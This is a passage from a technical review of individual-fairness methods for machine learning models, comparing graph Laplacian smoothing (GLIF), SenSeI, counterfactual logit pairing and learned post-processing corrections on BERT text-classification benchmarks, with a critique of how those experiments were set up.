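The original network also gave names popular among white Americans a different average score from names popular among African Americans. Smoothing narrowed this gap, again with less loss of accuracy than the projection. It did so because in this particular task all 94 names should get about the same score, and if they do, the two group averages must also be close. Equal averages, however, would not guarantee similar scores for individual names.

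GLIF gave the smaller spread across names, and GLIF-NRW gave the smaller race gap. Petersen and colleagues suggest that GLIF pulled names together in dense regions and left some in sparse regions nearly unchanged. This explanation fits the theorem, but they did not test it by measuring the density around the names. They saw no practical difference between the versions on the two BERT tasks.

GLIF can narrow a gap between groups only if the graph has edges connecting them. It preserves the average score of each connected part of the graph, so the race gap would not have changed if the two sets of names had formed separate parts.

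Later results with other graphs are mixed. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) spread the scores of a logistic regression along the edges of a graph for a set number of steps, a method closely related to GLIF. In 100 simulations, linking each person to their nearest neighbours reduced individual inconsistency by about a third. Smoothing left the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions about the same, and the authors call their group results "less satisfactory".

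They also tested the nearest-neighbour graph on three standard datasets. In the table, the group gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and inconsistency is the average difference between a person's prediction and the mean prediction for their five nearest neighbours. Both are in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Groups compared by | Group gap, before → after | Inconsistency, before → after |
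|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Age | 26.3 → 13.1 | 34.9 → 30.4 |
| COMPAS | Race | 10.0 → 10.6 | 6.2 → 6.0 |
| Adult income | Gender | 6.6 → 14.1 | 7.3 → 16.8 |

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues say the nearest-neighbour graph was the best of their graphs for group fairness because it gives people neighbours from both groups. But the averages they report "for all datasets" match only the German results, and both measures got worse on Adult. The underlying models may explain some of that decline, since the search covered training settings as well as graphs.

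Their graphs also used plain Euclidean distance between people's recorded features, whereas the metric in the word task was built to bring names together. So I expect GLIF to help groups mainly where the metric already places their members close together.

### Comparing each person with the neighbourhood average

Inconsistency of this kind belongs to a person, whereas the conditions above concern pairs. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, develop the idea into a fairness score for each individual:

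$$\mathrm{IF}_i = \Big| f_i - \sum_j P_{ij} f_j \Big|,$$

where the weights $P_{ij}$ add up to 1 and are larger for more similar people. A high score singles out someone whose prediction is unusual for the neighbourhood, which a list of violating pairs does not do directly.

This requirement is weaker than the pairwise one. If every pair within distance $\tau$ satisfies the local condition with constant $c$, nobody's score can exceed $c\tau$. The converse fails because differences in opposite directions cancel. In one of the paper's examples, a person with a prediction of 0.5 has two neighbours with predictions of 0 and 1. The person's score is zero, although each neighbour's prediction differs by 0.5. The same happens on the steep stretch in the test-marks example. An applicant halfway up has neighbours equally far above and below, so their score is near zero where the model is most sensitive.

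Zhao and Ng add the squared scores to the training loss and compare this with training under a Laplacian penalty. On Adult, they chose settings at which about 18 percent of people had a score above 0.005. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the classes, was 73.5 percent with the Laplacian penalty and 73.5 and 73.7 percent with two versions of their method.

On a salary dataset, the Laplacian penalty brought neighbours' predictions closer together but roughly doubled the prediction error, from 5,252 to 10,749. The authors' method raised it only to 5,586. However, they tried no lighter Laplacian penalty, and one might have done better. On FLCHAIN, a mortality dataset, the Laplacian penalty smoothed predictions very strongly with little loss of accuracy. The authors don't claim that any method is best overall.

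They also stress that adding or removing other people can change someone's score even if the prediction stays the same. With GLIF, a different batch can also change the corrected output itself. A person with no neighbours gets a perfect score by default, so Zhao and Ng report how many people have at least one. On WHAS, a small survival dataset, about a quarter had none. GLIF leaves such people's outputs unchanged, even if those outputs are unfair.

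Petersen and colleagues consider local individual fairness reasonable in many applications, but warn practitioners to check that it suits theirs. It may be enough for shortlisting job applicants, where the main worry is that near-identical candidates get different scores. A court would probably also want moderately different offences to receive moderately different sentences, but the local condition doesn't directly limit the difference in outcomes for pairs farther apart than $\epsilon$.

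## Post-processing compared with training for fairness

A developer who can still train the model can address fairness during training instead of correcting the model's outputs afterwards. Yurochkin and Sun (2020) introduced SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance), an in-processing method that adds a fairness penalty to the training loss. Petersen and colleagues compared GLIF with SenSeI on two text-classification tasks.

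### How SenSeI works

Yurochkin and Sun had correspondence studies in mind. In a well-known one, researchers answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés and assigned the names at random. The résumés with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks. A study like this makes one kind of change and measures the effect. SenSeI instead searches for the changes that affect the outputs most:

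$$R(h) = \sup \; \mathbb{E}\big[d_Y(h(X), h(X'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[d_X(X, X')\big] \le \epsilon.$$

Here $X$ is a random person from the population and $X'$ is an altered version of that person. The supremum is over all ways of altering people that move them by at most $\epsilon$ on average in the fair metric. A model satisfies distributional individual fairness with tolerances $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ if $R(h) \le \delta$.

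Because $\epsilon$ limits only the average movement, some people can move much farther than others. At the earlier university, marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the model outputs 0.2 below a mark of 50 and 0.8 above it, the largest effect with $\epsilon = 1$ comes from moving everybody within ten marks of the cut-off just across it. These applicants are 20 percent of the total and move five marks on average, so the average movement over all applicants is exactly 1. Their outputs change by 0.6, so $R$ is 0.12. If the output rose evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 across the range of marks, $R$ would be only 0.006. Distributional individual fairness therefore penalizes the hard cut-off, which perfectly satisfied the first form of local individual fairness.

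Yurochkin and Sun also prove a bound on the share of people the model can treat unfairly. For any $t > 0$, the share of people whose output changes by $t$ or more somewhere within distance $\epsilon$ is at most $\delta/t$. In the example, at most 20 percent of applicants could have their output change by 0.6 or more because of a one-mark difference. The true share is 2 percent, so the bound is loose.

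A second theorem shows that $R$ measured on a large enough sample is close to its value in the population, so a developer can in principle use the sample value to check a finished model. But computing $R$ for a neural network requires a search that can miss the worst case, which makes the measured value too low.

Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus $\rho R(h)$, where $\rho$ sets the weight of fairness. The definition of $R$ involves the whole population at once, which is awkward when training uses small batches. Yurochkin and Sun therefore rewrite it with a price $\mu$ for each unit of fair distance:

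$$R(h) = \inf_{\mu \ge 0} \Big\{ \mu\epsilon + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'} \big( d_Y(h(X), h(x')) - \mu\, d_X(X, x') \big)\Big] \Big\}.$$

In this form, the search can treat each example separately. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples.
2. For each example $x$, search for the $x'$ that changes the output most after subtracting $\mu$ times the fair distance.
3. Raise $\mu$ if the average distance between $x$ and $x'$ is more than $\epsilon$, and lower it, but not below zero, if the distance is less.
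4. Update the model to reduce the ordinary loss plus $\rho$ times the difference between the outputs for $x$ and $x'$.

The text experiments ran 100,000 rounds of this with $\rho = 5$. In the biography task, each search took 50 steps along directions that add no fair distance, then 10 steps in any direction, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. In the comment task, each search took only 10 steps, all along directions that add no fair distance, with $\epsilon = 0$. Since $\epsilon$ cannot limit moves along these directions, the number and size of the steps limited them in practice.

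### What each method needs

| | SenSeI | GLIF |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Parameters | Outputs |
| Labels | All training examples | Only for tuning the settings |
| Similarity | A metric that works for any input | A metric, or judgements about pairs in the batch |
| Test cases | None in advance | A whole batch |
| A person who arrives later | Run the model | Update once, or process the batch again |

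SenSeI needs a formula for the distance between inputs, because its search keeps producing new inputs that no annotator has seen. GLIF can instead work from an annotator's judgements. In the text experiments, SenSeI's new inputs were points in BERT's embedding space and need not correspond to any possible text.

SenSeI has the advantage once the model is in use, because it gives identical applicants the same output whenever they apply. Petersen and colleagues themselves describe in-processing as "arguably the most-effective type of intervention". A developer with access to both the model and a metric can try either method in IBM's inFairness package.

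### The two BERT tests

The first task, Bios, is to predict from an online biography which of 28 occupations a person has. Each biography has an altered copy with the gender pronouns and titles such as "Mr" swapped, and the name replaced with a random one of another gender. The second task, Toxicity, is to detect rude or disrespectful comments. The ordinary BERT model had learned to associate words such as "gay" with toxicity, because they are common in abuse. Each comment containing one of 50 identity words has altered copies in which that word is replaced with each of the others on the list.

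Prediction consistency is a strict measure on Toxicity, because a comment counts as consistent only if all its versions get the same class. If each of the 49 other words independently had a 1 percent chance of changing the class, only 61 percent of comments would be consistent, which is about what the ordinary model scored.

These are the 2021 results, in percent, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Bios: balanced accuracy | Bios: consistency | Toxicity: balanced accuracy | Toxicity: consistency |
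|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.6 | 94.2 | 80.9 | 61.4 |
| GLIF | 83.0 | 98.6 | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| GLIF-NRW | 83.4 | 98.8 | 80.3 | 84.4 |
| SenSeI | 84.3 | 97.7 | 79.1 | 77.3 |

On Toxicity, both versions of GLIF beat SenSeI on both measures. SenSeI's consistency varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points against about 1.3 for GLIF, but the gap of six or seven points is too large to be noise.

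On Bios, GLIF-NRW reduced the share of biographies whose predicted occupation depended on gender from 5.8 to 1.2 percent, and SenSeI reduced it to 2.3 percent. But GLIF-NRW lost 1.2 points of balanced accuracy, while SenSeI lost 0.3. An employer who wants a fair screening tool might reasonably choose either.

Yurochkin and Sun also tested a simpler training method, Counterfactual Logit Pairing (CLP), which penalizes differences between the logits of a training text and a randomly chosen altered copy. It needs no fair metric. CLP reached a consistency of 97.4 percent on Bios and 76.3 percent on Toxicity, very close to SenSeI's results. This suggests that most of the benefit on these tasks came from knowing which words should not matter, and that SenSeI's search for the worst case added little.

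### How fair the comparison is

Petersen and colleagues call the two approaches "not directly comparable" because they have different requirements. The numbers also seem to come from separate experiments. The SenSeI averages and standard deviations exactly match those of Yurochkin and Sun, so Petersen and colleagues probably copied them. The ordinary model in the earlier paper scored 84.2 and 94.2 percent on Bios, and 80.7 and 62.1 percent on Toxicity, so the starting points were similar but not identical.

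Both papers alter the texts in the same way and learn the Toxicity metric from a random 25 of the 50 identity words. But Yurochkin and Sun trained on 70 percent of the data, while Petersen and colleagues trained on 90 percent of the biographies and about 95 percent of the comments, which may explain their slightly better baselines.

In the experiments, Yurochkin and Sun used SenSeI to train only a small network, with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, on top of a BERT model that had already had ordinary fine-tuning. The fairness penalty never changed BERT's own parameters, although Petersen and colleagues describe SenSeI as a way of fine-tuning BERT. SenSeI therefore took less computation than their description suggests, and the experiments don't show how well it would do if it could change the whole model.

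The table also shows only one setting for each method. Yurochkin and Sun found that a larger $\rho$ raised consistency on Bios without reducing accuracy, so 97.7 percent may not be the highest consistency SenSeI can reach there.

The most serious problem is that Petersen and colleagues smoothed the original texts and the altered copies together in GLIF's batches. Copies made up half of the Bios batch and more than 96 percent of the Toxicity batch. Every text used to measure consistency therefore had its own altered versions available as neighbours, and consistency measures whether those versions get the same class.

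This probably helped GLIF a great deal. With the Bios setting of $\lambda = 10$, if an original and its copy are joined by an edge of weight 1 and have no other neighbours, smoothing shrinks the difference between their logits to 1/21 of its original size. Real applicants' biographies do not come with altered copies. It matters to applicants whether the output would have changed if their own biography had been different and the rest of the batch had stayed the same.

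The GLIF formula gives a rough estimate if we assume that the copy takes the original's place in the batch and has the same neighbours, all linked to each other with weight 1. With no neighbours, the whole difference in logits remains. With one neighbour, 52 percent of it remains, and with nine, 11 percent. GLIF would still help people with many neighbours, but people with few would get much less protection than the published figures suggest.

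Petersen and colleagues point out that GLIF had no information about which texts were copies or how they were made. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that the method was given the answers, since it had to find the copies through a metric learned from other texts. But the test data still contained those copies, which would be absent in normal use.

A better test, which would be easy to run, would randomly assign each original biography to one of two batches and its copy to the other, smooth the batches separately, and compare the results. The published experiments also processed each test set all at once, so they did not test the single update for new individuals.

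A developer could handle the 50 identity words without a graph by creating a version of each new comment for every word. Averaging the model's logits over the 50 versions and giving each version that average would make the predictions perfectly consistent. This method requires 50 runs of the model per comment and works only for words on the list. Neither paper includes it as a baseline, although it would show how much the graph adds.

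Consistency is also a poor measure of how much a prediction changes. Two versions of a comment with toxicity probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count as consistent, while versions with 0.49 and 0.51 do not. Yurochkin and Sun therefore measured how much the probabilities varied between versions. On Toxicity, SenSeI reduced the average standard deviation of these probabilities from 0.072 to 0.029. Petersen and colleagues do not report this figure for GLIF.

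### The Laplacian penalty in training

The same four authors took the penalty into training a year later. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, studied models that face a different population in use from the one they learned from. For example, a model might learn to recognize attorneys from mostly male biographies and then have to classify many female attorneys. Their objective is

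$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s} \ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + \frac{\lambda}{n^2}\, \mathbf{f}^\top L\, \mathbf{f},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the $n_s$ labelled training examples. The list $\mathbf{f}$ contains the model's outputs for all $n$ inputs, including unlabelled ones from the new population. Unlike GLIF, this objective keeps the outputs close to the true labels, but the developer must have inputs from the new population before training.

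Their theorem bounds the error in the new population. The bound is small if the model fits the training data, the model gives similar outputs to similar inputs in both populations, and the true relationship between inputs and labels does too. The last condition depends on the metric. Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs using only poodles and Persian cats, and then has to classify Dalmatians and Siamese cats. A metric that puts breeds of the same species close together will help, but one that groups animals by colour could make the model worse.

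The table shows results, in percentages, from experiments comparing several fairness methods. The "worse gender" column gives the lower of the two genders' accuracies for each occupation, averaged over occupations. The last column gives the share of harmless comments that the model correctly passed, averaged over the identity groups marked by annotators.

| Method | Bios: balanced accuracy | Bios: worse gender | Toxicity: balanced accuracy | Toxicity: harmless comments passed |
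|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2 | 77.9 | 80.7 | 79.4 |
| GLIF | 84.6 | 77.6 | 70.5 | 87.0 |
| SenSeI | 84.3 | 80.2 | 79.1 | 83.5 |
| CLP | 84.1 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 81.6 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that fairness methods consistently improve performance under such shifts, and that SenSeI does slightly better overall. The first conclusion overstates GLIF's results. GLIF did not improve performance for the worse-off gender on Bios. On Toxicity it passed more harmless comments, but balanced accuracy fell by ten points and varied widely between runs. Balanced accuracy gives harmless and toxic comments equal weight, so unless harmless comments outside the identity groups fared worse, the share of toxic comments GLIF caught must have dropped by at least 20 points.

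It is unclear which version of GLIF produced these results. The theory concerns training, but the description of the experiments does not specify whether the authors applied the penalty during training or afterwards. The paper also reports consistency of 98.8 percent on Bios and 84.4 percent on Toxicity, exactly the 2021 figures for GLIF-NRW, although the accuracies differ. The consistency figures may come from the earlier runs, so reading them together with the new accuracies is risky.

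Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to get individual fairness without a metric. They split the Bios training biographies into male and female ones and trained models to represent the two sets alike, using existing methods for adapting a model to a new population. For Toxicity, they made a similar split by identity words. The best of these methods raised consistency only from 94.2 to 95.5 percent on Bios and from 62.1 to 65.4 percent on Toxicity, far less than SenSeI or CLP did. A rough division into groups was therefore a poor substitute for knowing which individual texts are alike.

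### Learning a correction that works for new people

Some later post-processing methods avoid GLIF's dependence on a batch by learning a rule. Petersen and colleagues had considered methods that train a second model to correct the first, but thought them hard to apply to text. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, take this route with a weighted average:

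$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = \alpha(x)\, f_{\text{old}}(x) + (1 - \alpha(x))\, f_{\text{simple}}(x).$$

The old model stays fixed and can be a black box. The procedure learns a simple second model and a weight $\alpha(x)$ between 0 and 1, which can differ from person to person. It chooses them to minimize the average change from the old predictions plus a fairness penalty. The new output is a weighted average of the two models' outputs, with weight $\alpha(x)$ on the old model. If the old model outputs 0.2, the simple one outputs 0.6 and the weight is 0.75, the new output is $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. The result always lies between the two models' outputs, so probabilities remain valid.

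Zhao and Ng contrast this with FRAPPÉ, an earlier framework that turns in-processing methods into post-processing ones by adding a learned correction to the existing model's output. Both frameworks need data on group membership to learn the correction, but not to apply it. Zhao and Ng tested theirs on eight datasets covering classification, regression and survival analysis, and found it could reduce gaps between groups. They did not test individual fairness, although their framework allows other penalties.

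GLIF's Laplacian penalty looks like a natural candidate for learning a correction to a model's outputs, because it requires only the outputs for a set of people and the similarities between them. SenSeI's penalty would be harder to use with a closed model, since its search normally relies on gradients that an outside user cannot obtain. A correction learned with the Laplacian penalty would apply to new people immediately and give identical applicants identical outputs. It might also leave larger differences between neighbours than GLIF does, because a simple rule cannot adjust each person's output separately.
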